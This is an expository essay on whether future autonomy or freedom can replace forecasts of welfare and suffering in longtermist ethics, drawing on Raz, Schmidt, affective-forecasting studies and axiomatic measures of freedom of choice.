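# Autonomy as a standard for judging the long-term future: can freedom stand in for an estimate of suffering?

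## What does it mean to judge the future by autonomy?

In moral and political philosophy, autonomy means directing one's own life. Philosophers have long argued about how much it should count beside happiness, health and other things people want, and the same argument now comes up about the long-term future. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, need a way to judge which of two possible futures is better. The obvious way is to compare how well people would live and how much they would suffer in each, but nobody knows how to forecast that over centuries. Some writers therefore propose comparing how free people would be, either instead of forecasting their feelings or in addition to it.

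Imagine two futures, some centuries off. In the managed future, an administration competently picks everyone's work, home and companions. Its citizens are healthy and calm, and nearly all would call themselves content. They could not live differently, though few want to. In the open future, the same number of people choose among many kinds of life, can leave one for another, and have nobody directing them. We don't know whether most of them flourish or a great many are lonely and anxious.

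Suppose, using invented numbers, that average welfare (how well a life goes for the one who lives it) is 7 out of 10 in the managed future. In the open future it is 9 if things turn out well and 3 if they turn out badly. Let p be the probability that they turn out well. Someone who ranks futures by expected welfare prefers the open one only if 9p + 3(1 − p) > 7, which means p > 2/3. That ranking depends on p, and nobody has a method for finding p. Someone who ranks futures by autonomy puts the open one first without needing to know p. This makes the proposal attractive, but it is also alarming, because that person would still put the open future first after learning that p was zero.

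The example is designed to make the two standards conflict, and they may conflict less in ordinary politics. Critics of happiness as a policy goal worry that governments pursuing it will reduce their citizens' options. Weijers (2017), in *Does increasing national happiness require decreasing freedom or determining social values?*, replies that any reasonable policy goal restricts some freedom and that happiness threatens freedom no more than the alternatives do. If he is right, a government can aim at happiness without moving towards the managed future.

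### Three theories of welfare

How bad the managed future looks depends partly on one's view of welfare. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering, so they do not object to the managed future as such. On their view, its citizens are better off if they feel better than people in the open future would.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or at least what they want most or would still want on reflection. The verdict is less clear here. The managed citizens have most of what they want, so on a simple count they do well, but the administration has had their whole lives to influence what they want. A desire theorist who counts only the wants that people would keep if they knew the alternatives has to guess what these citizens would still want after a month in the open future. A general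 objection to desire theories is that they get the explanation backwards, since people want things like friendship because those things are already good.

That objection leads some philosophers to objective-list theories, which hold that certain things improve a person's life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The list usually includes friendship, knowledge, success and health, and a list theorist can add autonomy. The managed citizens then lack something that would make their lives better, even though no survey of their moods would show it.

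Suffering lowers welfare on all three accounts. For hedonists it does so directly, and for desire theorists it does so because people in pain want the pain to stop. Hardly any list theorist would call a life of agony good because it contained the other goods on the list. So a longtermist who holds any of these theories needs to estimate future suffering, which the autonomy proposal is meant to make easier.

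### Having options and directing a life

"Freedom" and "autonomy" are often used as synonyms, but the proposal means different things depending on which one its defender has in mind. *The Freedom of Future People* (Schmidt 2023) uses option-freedom, the range of things a person is actually able to do. Schmidt adopts what he calls the Ability View: a person is free to do something if and only if they are able to do it. On a rival account, a person is free to do whatever other people do not prevent. A villager who is legally allowed to visit the capital but cannot pay the fare is free to go on the rival account but not on the Ability View. The choice between these accounts matters a good deal over long periods, because wealth and technology will determine what future people can do at least as much as laws will.

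Autonomy asks for more than options. The philosopher Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as, in some meaningful sense, the author of their own life. His fellow philosopher John Danaher sums up Raz's account in a passage that a reader quoted beneath *Towards a measure of Autonomy and what it means for EA* (2017), by WillPearson. In that summary authorship has three conditions:

- Rationality: the person has ends, and can reason about the means to them.
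- Optionality: the person has an adequate range of ends and means to choose from.
- Independence: nobody coerces or manipulates the person while they choose and act.

Danaher notes that one can treat Raz's three conditions as thresholds, which a person either meets or fails, or as matters of degree. He leans towards degrees, probably with a minimum on each condition. Autonomy then has three dimensions, and different mixtures can add up to the same overall level. He is troubled by cases where people score high on one condition and low on another. Anyone who wants to rank whole futures faces the same problem. Thresholds would let them only count the people who pass. To compare finer differences, they would have to use degrees and decide how much manipulation an extra thousand options will offset, which Raz's conditions do not determine.

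Option-freedom covers little beyond the optionality condition. A shopkeeper held at gunpoint can still refuse to open the till, so he has some choice, but he is not independent. Odysseus gave up options to keep control of his own voyage when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. Schmidt allows that freedom and autonomy can also diverge in whole outcomes. One outcome might contain a great deal of freedom but very little autonomy because the other conditions for autonomy are missing, while another has less freedom and more autonomy.

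*Developing survey measures of inequality of autonomy in the UK* (2012) divides autonomy into similar parts: self-reflection, active or delegated decision-making, and a wide variety of high-quality options. A patient who delegates a decision to her doctor has still decided something. Likewise, citizens who had handed their affairs to an administration and could take them back would have much more autonomy than those of the managed future. The paper also lists three barriers to autonomy: coercion, structural constraints such as a lack of advice and support, and conditioned expectations. The last is a particular problem in the managed future, because people raised to expect nothing else might go on living as before even if the administration lifted every restriction.

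In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen uses "autonomy" in another sense, to mean roughly a psychological capacity for self-government. A prisoner can have that capacity in full while lacking nearly every option worth having. The broader, Razian sense is the useful one for judging futures, because no one who uses autonomy as the standard wants a future full of capable prisoners to count as a good one.

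### Constituent, proxy or criterion

Someone who says we should want a more autonomous future may be making any of three claims, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

People who judge the future by autonomy may mean that it is a constituent of welfare, part of a good life whatever else it leads to. They can defend this by arguing about theories of welfare and about cases. For example, if a person lost their say over their own life but their feelings, health and friendships stayed the same, would their life be worse for them? A hedonist has to answer no. A desire theorist will answer yes if the person wanted that say, and an objective list theorist can answer yes regardless. Even if everyone answered yes, autonomy would be only one part of welfare among several, and a longtermist would still have to estimate the rest, including suffering.

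They may mean instead that autonomy is a proxy, a quantity worth tracking because it moves with welfare and is easier to estimate. Here the defence has to be empirical. Suppose some policy changes autonomy by ΔA, and each unit of autonomy adds b units of welfare. The total change in welfare is then

ΔW = b·ΔA + r,

where r stands for everything the policy does to welfare by other routes. Anyone who looks only at ΔA is betting that b is positive under future conditions, and that r is not large and negative in just those cases where ΔA is large and positive. Both bets can fail. WillPearson supplies an awkward case for the second himself when he warns that people with greatly increased abilities might release deadly viruses by accident. That would be a gain in what people can do and a disaster by another route. There is also a difference between a proxy that causes welfare and one that merely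 accompanies it. If rich societies are both freer and happier because they are rich, a forecaster can still use freedom as a sign of happiness, at least while the pattern lasts, but a government that increased freedom alone would get nothing for it.

Or they may mean that autonomy replaces welfare as the ultimate criterion for ranking outcomes. Evidence about whether autonomy correlates with happiness could neither establish nor refute this view. Its defender must be willing to say that the open future is better even if everybody in it will be miserable, and must explain why. The best basis for an explanation is the idea that people have authority over their own lives whether or not they use it well. Mogensen argues for an extreme version of a related idea, that an agent could be autonomous without being a welfare subject, meaning that its life could not go well or badly for it, and that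 its autonomy would still merit respect. If so, welfare cannot be the only reason for respecting autonomy.

Respecting autonomy does not by itself give a way to rank futures. Schmidt distinguishes promoting freedom from respecting it. Promoting freedom is the right response if freedom is good for people and societies. Respecting it means not interfering with people who set their own ends, even when interference would do them good. Someone can owe respect to every existing autonomous agent without having a view on whether a world with more autonomy is better. Judging futures by autonomy requires the further premise that more autonomy is better.

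In a weaker version of the full criterion claim, autonomy and welfare both count in the final ranking. Many people probably hold something like this. It is easier to believe than the full claim, but it still requires a forecast of suffering, since one cannot weigh autonomy against suffering without some idea of how much suffering there will be. Of all these positions, only the proxy claim and the full criterion claim would let a longtermist skip the estimate. The proxy claim relies on evidence that autonomy can stand in for the estimate, while under the full criterion claim the estimate does not affect the ranking.

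### What Pearson proposed

WillPearson stated the proposal most directly in a July 2017 post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have. He labelled the post exploratory. He wrote that effective altruists already refer to autonomy as a value, but that he had not seen anyone formalise it in a way that would let them estimate how today's decisions affect autonomy later.

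He defines autonomy as the ability to do something by yourself. You can open a door autonomously, but you can't turn on a light autonomously unless you live off the grid, because other people maintain the wires and the power station and could stop. Depending on agents who might decide to withdraw reduces your autonomy. Breathing depends on plants, but they will not all suddenly stop producing oxygen, so we still breathe autonomously. He then builds a measure that compares how many important activities a person can carry out with how far those activities extend through space and how much they depend on other people.

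Raz's autonomous person may rely on thousands of strangers for bread and electricity, provided that none of them coerces or manipulates her. WillPearson means something closer to self-sufficiency, and he gives five reasons for wanting it. The larger economic and political system may be fragile, and people who can manage without it would be insulated from its collapse. It may stop needing them, for instance if automation takes their work and no basic income replaces their wages. They may object to what it does, such as keeping slaves or polluting the sea, and want no part in it. It may turn hostile, as authoritarian and racist governments have done. Or they may want to live somewhere beyond its reach, such as space. Each of these gives a person who has other things to protect a reason to want a way out.

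One commenter objected that the reasons given support autonomy only by way of other values, and asked why we shouldn't reduce the risk of catastrophe and look after displaced workers directly. He added that it isn't obvious which side of a dispute autonomy will help, since the larger system might be enforcing a ban on slavery while the people opting out want slaves. He suspected a more general mistake, in which people start to value a means for its own sake and then reach bad conclusions when circumstances change. His example was a future in which a benevolent AI runs the world and the old reasons for autonomy no longer apply.

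WillPearson said that he did hold autonomy as a value, but did not think he could argue anyone into valuing something for its own sake. He argued instead for having more than one value. A second value can break ties between outcomes that are equal in well-being. It can also give you something to optimise when what you ultimately care about is too complicated to compute or requires information you cannot get, as long as the two generally go together. His example was that nobody can measure everyone's flourishing, but one might promote political freedom because it makes flourishing more probable.

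The commenter rejected the tie-breaking argument because two values will also produce ties, and if two outcomes really are equally good, the tie doesn't need breaking. He replied to the other argument, in effect, that it was true but irrelevant, because it gives no reason to value the correlate for itself. He was right. Optimising a correlate of flourishing means using it as a proxy, so WillPearson's strongest argument in the exchange supports the proxy claim.

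He seems to have moved towards this view himself. Later in the same discussion he conceded that he might have presented the idea wrongly at first, and that his measure was more like trying to grow the world economy than like a "base value". Few people think economic output is good in itself. Most pursue growth because it tends to bring other things they want, and they can reconsider when it stops doing so. He was pointing readers to a follow-up post at the time. Unsigned extracts on Giving Compass, a website for donors, very probably come from that post, since they repeat the comparison with the world economy almost word for word. The extracts name two goals, a more robust society and a happier one, and recommend autonomy as a way to work towards happiness "without having to measure human happiness at each point". They also deny that autonomy is the one measure that overrides all others.

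One passage in the extracts is hard to reconcile with the rest. The writer says that directly optimising for happiness is probably not what we want, since we might end up altering our brain chemistry to be happy all the time for no reason while doing nothing. That may be right, but someone who uses freedom as a proxy for happiness and then rejects this outcome must value something other than happiness alone. Happiness combined with activity, achievement or self-direction would fit the objection better. In that case the writer holds an objective-list view of welfare, quite possibly with autonomy on the list, and is making both the constituent claim and the proxy claim. The two claims are compatible, but evidence linking freedom to reported happiness would support only the proxy claim.

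### Schmidt's long-term liberalism

Schmidt, a political philosopher, reaches a similar recommendation from the liberal tradition. His "long-term liberalism" holds that freedom should be a central goal for those who design institutions, make public policy and shape social norms. It also holds that they should often pay particular attention to how they can expect their choices to affect the distribution of freedom in the long-term future. The "long term" may mean the whole future of humanity or only the next several hundred to several thousand years. He intends the view both for people who think the long term is the key priority and for those who think it is one priority among others.

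To compare outcomes, Schmidt adds up everyone's freedom, giving more weight to those who have less. If F is a person's overall freedom, an outcome's score is the sum of g(F) over all persons, where g always increases with F but at a decreasing rate. So a new option for someone with few options adds more to the total than the same option for someone with many. He also assumes that respect for persons requires guaranteeing everyone a sufficient measure of freedom.

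Schmidt separates two questions about how to rank outcomes. The first is which outcome is really better in terms of what has value in itself (his example is wellbeing). The second is which ranking would be a sensible governing principle for institutions, policy and norms. He offers freedom as an answer to the second question, and does not make the criterion claim or propose that freedom should replace welfare. He considers only freedom's instrumental value. He leaves open whether it also has intrinsic value, but suspects that most of its value would be instrumental even if it did.

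Schmidt does think that freedom has instrumental value beyond helping people get particular things. He borrows the philosopher Ian Carter's notion of non-specific value, the value of having options whatever they turn out to be used for. Carter compares this to the value of money, which people want partly to satisfy desires they do not have yet and could not name. Schmidt argues that freedom has this kind of value for individuals, because they change their minds about what they enjoy and must be able to reject some options to count as agents at all. He argues that it also has this value for societies, because their members differ in what they value and can learn from one another's experiments. He adds that longtermists who are unsure about the facts and about morality have extra reason to favour freedom.

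This makes freedom the stronger kind of proxy, because it is supposed to cause the good things and not just correlate with them. Evidence about freedom's effects could therefore undermine Schmidt's case in a way that it could not undermine the criterion claim. If more options reliably made people's lives worse under some future conditions, and made their societies worse at learning and at mutual respect, he would lose most of his case for freedom under those conditions. Only the small part he leaves open would remain, that freedom may have intrinsic value as a constituent of autonomy.

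### The precedent in development economics

The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach, an established way of judging lives by what people are able to do rather than how they feel. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of things they could really do and be. Suppose two people have eaten nothing for three days, one because she is fasting and the other because there is no food. Their hunger may feel much the same, but Sen's approach distinguishes them because the faster could eat. It also takes account of very poor prospects that a happiness survey tends to miss because people sometimes learn to be cheerful about them. So the citizens of the managed future would score badly on capability, however contented they were.

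The forum post *the capability approach* describes the approach as very popular in international development and neglected among effective altruists. It recommends the approach over measures of happiness and preference satisfaction for thinking about human welfare and how to improve it. This precedent therefore supports treating real opportunities as part of welfare, or as a guide to it, more than it supports discarding welfare. The autonomy proposal also shares a difficulty with the capability approach. There are a huge number of possible capability sets, and people would value them differently, so those who apply the approach usually rely on a few things that most lives need, such as health, schooling and income. Critics then ask who chose those things and whether anyone consulted the people concerned. Development agencies can at least do so, but longtermists cannot consult people who will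 live in the year 3000.

Progress in measuring freedom has been slow even for people alive today. In *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, Silva-Leander (2011) points out that more than three decades after Sen first set out the capability approach, practitioners had yet to measure a single capability set. He proposes measuring autonomy, in the sense he draws from Immanuel Kant, instead of opportunities. This is surprising, because options at least seem countable.

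## Is future freedom easier to forecast than future feeling?

Even if someone worked out how to count options, a longtermist would have to count them for people who do not exist yet. Freedom is only useful as a stand-in for welfare if that is easier than foreseeing how those people will feel. The argument that it is easier has four steps:

1. How people feel depends on their circumstances and on how they react to them.
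2. People's reactions are hard to predict.
3. What options people have depends on their circumstances alone.
4. So options are safer to forecast than feelings.

A small model helps to test this. Let C be a score for how favourable people's circumstances are. Suppose that their freedom F just equals C, and that their welfare W, which here means how they feel, is

W = aC + R,

where a is how strongly circumstances affect feelings and R covers the reactions that nobody foresees. A forecast of F goes wrong only if the forecaster is wrong about C, whereas a forecast of W can also go wrong because of R. But suppose people get used to nearly everything, so that a is close to zero. A forecaster could then know almost nothing about C and still predict W quite well, by guessing that people will feel about as they usually do. If a and R were both small, feelings would be the easier thing to forecast.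 So the argument needs evidence about how people react, and psychologists have collected a fair amount of it.

Options depend on circumstances alone only if "circumstances" includes people's health, skills and confidence. On the Ability View, which Schmidt adopts, someone who is too frightened to leave the house is arguably not free to leave it. He also cites psychologists who argue that people without choices develop learned helplessness. Confidence, in turn, depends partly on how people react to what happens to them.

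### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own emotions affective forecasting. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert did much of the early work. Researchers usually ask people how happy they will be some time after an event, then compare the answers with how happy people are at that point.

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) began with 532 psychology students in Texas. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness two months after one would average 3.89. Students whose relationships had ended within the past two months reported 5.42, slightly above the forecasters' own current happiness of 5.27. Predictions about being in a relationship were much more accurate. Single students predicted a happiness of 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students who had been in one for up to six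 months reported 5.91.

Some of the students who reported on a break-up had presumably wanted it, so the researchers turned to an event that hardly anybody wants. They asked assistant professors how happy they would be if their university refused them tenure (a permanent post). The professors predicted an average happiness of 3.42 over the next five years, while people who had been refused tenure within the past five years reported 4.71. That second group had only seven people, so its average is uncertain. For the sixth to tenth years, the professors predicted 4.97 and a group of thirteen reported 5.23, which is not a reliable difference. The professors correctly expected to recover but underestimated how fast they would. Their longer-range forecasts were more accurate, so emotional forecasts do not always get worse further into the future.

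Both studies compared forecasters with other people, who may already have differed from them. A third study followed the same voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of the 57 a month later. Before the vote, supporters of the losing candidate rated their happiness at 5.00 and expected it to be 4.07 a month after a loss. When the month had passed, they reported 5.33. Their opinion of the winner had also improved more than they expected, although he had not yet taken office.

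Across the three studies, the overestimate was sizeable for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) and small for good ones (between 0.02 and 0.12). Gilbert and colleagues suspect that people explain bad events away without noticing, and so don't allow for this when they predict their feelings. In one of their laboratory experiments, students either received or imagined receiving a poor verdict on their personality, from a computer program or from a team of skilled clinicians, whose verdict is harder to dismiss. In this and two similar experiments, the forecasters expected their bad feelings to last equally long whether or not the event was easy to explain away, even though this affects how people recover.

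When people predict their feelings about an event, they also forget about the rest of their lives. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, asked 27 football fans at the University of Virginia how they would feel after a match two months away. One group expected a win to leave them 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, on a nine-point scale. Virginia won, and they were 0.14 points below it. Another group first filled in an hour-by-hour diary of what they would be doing on the Monday after the match. They predicted a rise of only 0.08 points and were in fact 0.54 below their usual level. With so few fans, the evidence that the diary reduced the error was only marginal (p = .10). A separate sample makes it plausible that other things soon occupy fans' attention. When the researchers asked fans on Mondays and Tuesdays what had been on their minds, three of the 283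 answers mentioned the previous Saturday's match.

### What the forecasters thought they were predicting

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that the usual procedure exaggerates people's errors in predicting their feelings. An experimenter asks you to imagine that your candidate has lost and then asks how happy you will be in general. You take this to mean how you will feel about the loss. Later the experimenter asks how happy you are in general, without mentioning the election, and compares your answer with your prediction of how you would feel about the loss.

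Levine and colleagues tested this on the 2008 American presidential election, using 394 students who clearly preferred one candidate. They randomly assigned the students to predict either their feelings in general or their feelings about the result, and to report one or the other afterwards. Students who predicted and reported their feelings about the result were accurate. The overestimate appeared when students predicted their feelings in general and later reported them without any mention of the election. In further studies, most participants misread the general question in the way the researchers suspected, and clarifying it reduced the error.

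In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) objected that the meta-analysis accompanying these experiments left out many studies that contradicted its claim and miscoded some of those it included. For studies that asked about a particular event after a delay, Levine's team put the overestimate at 0.37 standard deviations, while Wilson and Gilbert put it at 0.53.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered with another experiment. People read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story. Their average prediction was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the whole story reported 4.33 straight afterwards, 3.41 after filler questions, such as how well written it was, and 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video. The average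 prediction was therefore close to the first reaction but far above how people felt after the video.

A longtermist can mostly ignore the argument about coding, because Levine and colleagues agree with the other side that people overestimate how much an event will change their overall emotional state. A welfare forecast concerns that overall state, since the citizens of the managed future will not spend all day thinking about their administration.

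### Getting used to things, and changing

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency to drift back towards one's usual level of happiness after life gets better or worse. If adaptation were complete, a would be zero in the long run, and people would feel much the same whichever future they got.

Adaptation is not always complete. The psychologist Richard Lucas (2007) used two large surveys that questioned the same people year after year, and studied the 679 people in one and 272 in the other who became disabled during the survey. Their well-being fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations, and he found little sign of recovery in the following years. He had their answers from before the disability, so he did not have to compare them with other people or rely on their memories. So *a* seems to be near zero for an election and well above zero for a serious disability, and a forecaster has to know which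 of these a future condition resembles.

Tastes change too, and people underestimate by how much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. People generally predicted less change than people ten years older reported. That comparison relies on the older people's memories of their former selves, but the same mistake appeared in questions about spending. On average, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a band today that was their favourite ten years ago.

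### From next year to the year 3000

People made these errors about themselves, mostly over months or a few years, but the errors don't prove that forecasts about strangers a thousand years away are hopeless. The Texas students were wrong because they relied on imagination. Anyone who had asked a few classmates with a recent break-up would have predicted about 5.4 and been right. The errors also tend to run in one direction, so a forecaster can correct for them by expecting people to cope with most misfortunes better than they fear.

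Longtermists cannot ask anyone how life in the year 3000 feels, because nobody has lived it. They have to imagine it, and the known causes of error in predicting feelings apply with more force. Gilbert and colleagues point out that "going blind" can mean anything from a slow congenital loss of sight to an injury during a rescue, and that people picture one version without noticing the others. "Living under an administration" covers many more versions. A reader who recoils from the managed future is probably thinking about the administration and leaving out the dinners, jokes and football matches.

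People are generally highly accurate at one part of affective forecasting, predicting whether an event will feel good or bad, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022). Wilson and Gilbert's review, *Affective Forecasting* (2003), notes that life would be very difficult otherwise, since people would go out in down coats on hot days expecting to be comfortable. This ability should carry over to strangers as long as they have bodies and needs like ours. We can be confident, for example, that future humans will find burns painful. For someone whose main aim is to prevent agony, this kind of forecast about feelings may be the most important.

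The research therefore supports a limited version of the claim that reactions are hard to predict, namely that we are bad at judging how strongly and for how long a change in circumstances will affect people's lives as a whole. This applies to most of the differences between the managed future and the open one, but not to torture or famine.

### Why unknown tastes favour a larger menu

If we don't know what future people will enjoy, we could leave them able to get whatever it turns out to be. This is the thought behind Carter's non-specific value and his comparison of freedom with money. Someone who doesn't know what she will want at sixty still has a reason to save money.

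Money is useful for unknown purposes because people can exchange it for almost anything. The comparison is limited because most options can't be exchanged this way. Someone who is free to hunt whales cannot trade that for being free to see a doctor. Health, education and spare time are more like money because they help with nearly anything a person might want to do.

The economist David Kreps gave the idea a precise form in 1979. In his set-up a person first picks a menu and later picks one thing from it. Someone who already knows her later tastes only needs her favourite item to be there, and gains nothing from the rest. Kreps considered people who may prefer a menu of two things to either thing alone. He proved that if they never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it, and also meet a consistency condition, we can describe them as if they were unsure of their later tastes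 and expected to pick the best item once they knew. In a version with probabilities, a menu M is worth

V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s),

where p(s) is the probability of ending up with taste s, u(x, s) is how good item x is for someone with that taste, and the maximum is over the items on the menu.

Suppose a woman will live either in a city or on a farm in ten years. City life will be worth 10 to her if she comes to like company and 2 if she comes to like quiet. These values are reversed for farm life, and she thinks the two tastes are equally likely. If she commits to either place now, she gets 6 on average. If she keeps both options open, she gets 10 whichever taste she develops. Keeping them open is therefore worth 4 points more than committing now, but it would add nothing if she already knew she would come to like company.

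Those 4 points depend on her choosing well later, and choosing a home also requires affective forecasting. If she picks the life that suits her with probability q, keeping both open is worth 10q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 8q, which is more than 6 only if q is above one half. So the evidence that casts doubt on our forecasts of other people's feelings also casts some doubt on how well they will use their options. Schmidt partly answers this by recommending that people explore before committing to a career, a partner or a house, which they can only do if they have several options. Living on a farm for a year, for example, would make her much more likely to choose well.

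### Schmidt's case from uncertainty

Schmidt applies this thinking to societies and long periods. He suggests three features to look for in a longtermist action when nobody can predict its effects well, and argues that actions that increase freedom tend to have all three.

One is robustness, which means doing some good, or at least no great harm, across many ways the future might go and many moral views. He gives the example of a fundamentalist theocracy. It might have a tiny chance of being the best political system, but on many credible views it is far more wrong than liberal democracy, so setting one up would be a terrible gamble. Freedom is robust because people with very different moral views value it, and because it stays useful if people's wants change. But people who agree that freedom is valuable can still disagree about how valuable it is. Someone who thinks extreme suffering outweighs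 everything else can accept all this and still rank a free future with a lot of agony last.

Schmidt also wants actions to be reversible. Plans depend on predictions, and later people will need room to change course when the predictions fail. They will probably know more than we do, and certainly more about their own problems. He calls for a "temporal subsidiarity principle", under which we leave decisions to people who live closer in time to the problem. This is a good reason not to settle contested moral questions for them, but a less clear reason to increase everyone's freedom, because free people can do irreversible things, such as hunting a species to extinction.

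Schmidt's last consideration is that we can empower later people through education, research, sound public institutions and accumulated capital. Free societies should get better at this over time, because they can try more things and discuss the results openly. A failed experiment harms a few people, and everyone who comes later can learn from it. Schmidt adds the condition that future people must be better placed to choose wisely. If they are more powerful without being wiser or kinder, giving them more power may do harm.

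Schmidt claims that freedom will be worth having even if we are wrong about tastes, facts and morality. That can be true even if it is hard to forecast how much freedom people will have. A traveller can be sure that cash will be useful in a country she knows nothing about, and still have no idea how much she will have left when she arrives.

### Forecasting the menu

To forecast how free people will be in the year 3000, we would have to forecast their technology and institutions. Someone in 1700 could have predicted that people in 2000 would hate toothache and grieve for their children, but not that they would be able to fly to another continent or take antibiotics, so in that case feelings were easier to foresee than options. Schmidt's own survey of the long-term future ranges from nuclear winter and permanent dictatorship to a world where artificial intelligence has vastly expanded what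 people can do. He thinks the possible levels of freedom vary widely, which gives him a reason to care about future freedom but also makes C very uncertain.

As a rough illustration, suppose that in the model from the start of this section a policy raises the expected value of C by 2 points, a is one half, and R has a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that the forecaster's errors are independent and normally distributed. If her uncertainty about C has a standard deviation of 1 with or without the policy, the policy has a 92 per cent chance of increasing freedom and a 63 per cent chance of increasing welfare, so freedom is easier to forecast, as the argument claims. If that standard deviation is 10, as seems reasonable over many centuries, the chances fall to 56 and 55 per cent. The two are so close because uncertainty about reactions adds little to such a large uncertainty about circumstances.

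Even the first pair of numbers supports freedom as a proxy less than it seems to. Someone who tracks freedom because she cares about welfare can be 92 per cent sure of getting more freedom, but only 63 per cent sure of getting what she cares about. People's reactions still affect welfare even if she leaves them out of the forecast. A proxy can save her the work of estimating those reactions, and it may protect her from the biases of affective forecasting, but it can't make the welfare outcome more certain.

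Schmidt assumes that better options, by some plausible standard of value, add more to a person's freedom than worse ones. To apply such a standard to future people, we need some idea of what will be good for them, and that may require predicting what they will want or enjoy. A forecaster can consider only things like health and education, which are useful for almost any purpose. This is sensible for humans, but the less future beings resemble us, the less we know about what is useful to them.

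### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think the difficulty is worse than wide uncertainty. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding describes long-term cluelessness as the idea that we have no clue which actions are likely to make the long-term future better or worse, though he is sceptical of it. Some kinds of ignorance about the future can be ignored. If you help someone across the road, you slightly alter the traffic, and over the centuries this may change which people exist, but you have no more reason to expect harm from that than good. Hilary Greaves argues that the serious cases are those where we have real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them.

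An action can have opposing long-term effects on freedom, just as it can on welfare. More schooling may give people a wider choice of lives for centuries, but it may also speed up the invention of techniques that let a government watch everybody. Someone who cannot weigh these effects on welfare probably cannot weigh them on freedom either.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, reply that some long-run effects are predictable. They compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. Nobody can say where the ball will be in an hour while it is still rolling, but if it drops into the hole it will stay there. Human extinction is similarly persistent, and we can make it less likely. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could reduce the risk of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two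 million.

This reply helps forecasters of freedom and forecasters of feeling equally, since both can be sure that extinct people have neither options nor feelings. Greaves and colleagues concede that if future lives will be bad overall, extinction might be the lesser evil. So a longtermist who cares about welfare cannot conclude that survival is better just because it leaves people with more options. She also needs at least a rough view on whether their lives will be worth living, which is the estimate the autonomy proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

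The proposal does better when the question is who should decide. In the city and farm example, if we could settle today which one people will live in a thousand years from now, and we picked the life that suits them with probability r, our decision would be worth 2 + 8r. Leaving both open is worth 2 + 8q, where q is the probability that they pick correctly for themselves. So we should leave both open whenever q is greater than r. It is hard to believe that our guess from a thousand years away would be better than their choice between lives they can see and try. To reach this conclusion, we only need to compare their knowledge of their lives with our knowledge of them. We don't need to know how happy they will be or how many options they will have in total.

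This argument is the best defence of freedom under deep uncertainty, but it works only if one of our decisions would still bind people that far ahead, and few would. It also assumes that the people who choose will live with the result, whereas a ruler may know that city life suits him and still send everyone else to live on farms.

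## How can freedom or autonomy be measured?

We can leave a decision to later people without putting a number on how free they will be, but ranking whole futures by freedom requires such a number, or at least a way to tell which of two people is freer. Economists who work on this usually look for a rule that ranks any two menus by how much freedom they offer. A menu, or opportunity set, contains all the options from which a person can choose only one, such as the careers open to her.

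### Counting options

The simplest rule is to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three assumptions, or axioms, has to rank menus this way:

- No choice: all menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- Some choice: a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of those two.
- Independence: if the same new option joins two menus, their ranking stays as it was. It also stays as it was if both menus lose an option they shared.

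They also assume that if menu A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.

Four careers are enough to illustrate the argument. Someone who can only become a doctor is exactly as free as someone who can only grow barley, since neither has a choice. If both can now grow oats as well, independence makes them equally free again, so {doctor, oats} ties with {barley, oats}. Likewise, someone who can only grow oats ties with someone who can only teach, and if both can also become doctors, {doctor, oats} ties with {doctor, teacher}. So {doctor, teacher} ties with {barley, oats}. More steps of this kind show that any two menus of the same size tie. Similar steps show that bigger menus always rank higher. {doctor, teacher} ranks above {teacher}, so if barley is added to both, {doctor, teacher, barley} ranks above {teacher, barley}, and therefore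 above every other menu of two.

Counting options gives terrible and trivial ones the same weight as good ones. Potoms and Lauwers discuss a person who has twelve equally good options and gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. By this measure, she is now freer. Pattanaik and Xu themselves wrote that such an option would not normally increase anyone's freedom, and even in 1990 they called counting a "naive principle". Trivial options are a more practical worry, because the administration of the managed future could let its citizens choose among ten thousand wallpaper patterns, and they would then count as freer than people who can choose among a hundred ways of life.

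Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms in turn and concluded that the no-choice axiom is the main source of the result. If we require only that a second option never reduces freedom, and not that it increases it, the only new ranking allowed is one on which all menus are equally free. If we also stop assuming that a ranking survives when both menus lose an option, we may count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. This might suit someone who, like Raz, thinks that autonomy requires an adequate range of options and not an endless one. Below the ceiling, though, an option such as beheading still counts as much as one such as medicine.

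Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, considers that same axiom beyond doubt. He thinks a person with only one option has no freedom, whatever that option is. The four careers suggest a way to accept this without measuring freedom by counting options. The doctor and the barley grower may be equally unfree while each has one option, but adding the option to grow oats gives the doctor a real alternative, while it offers the barley grower almost the same life. If so, the independence axiom is wrong, because how much freedom an option adds depends on which options the person already has.

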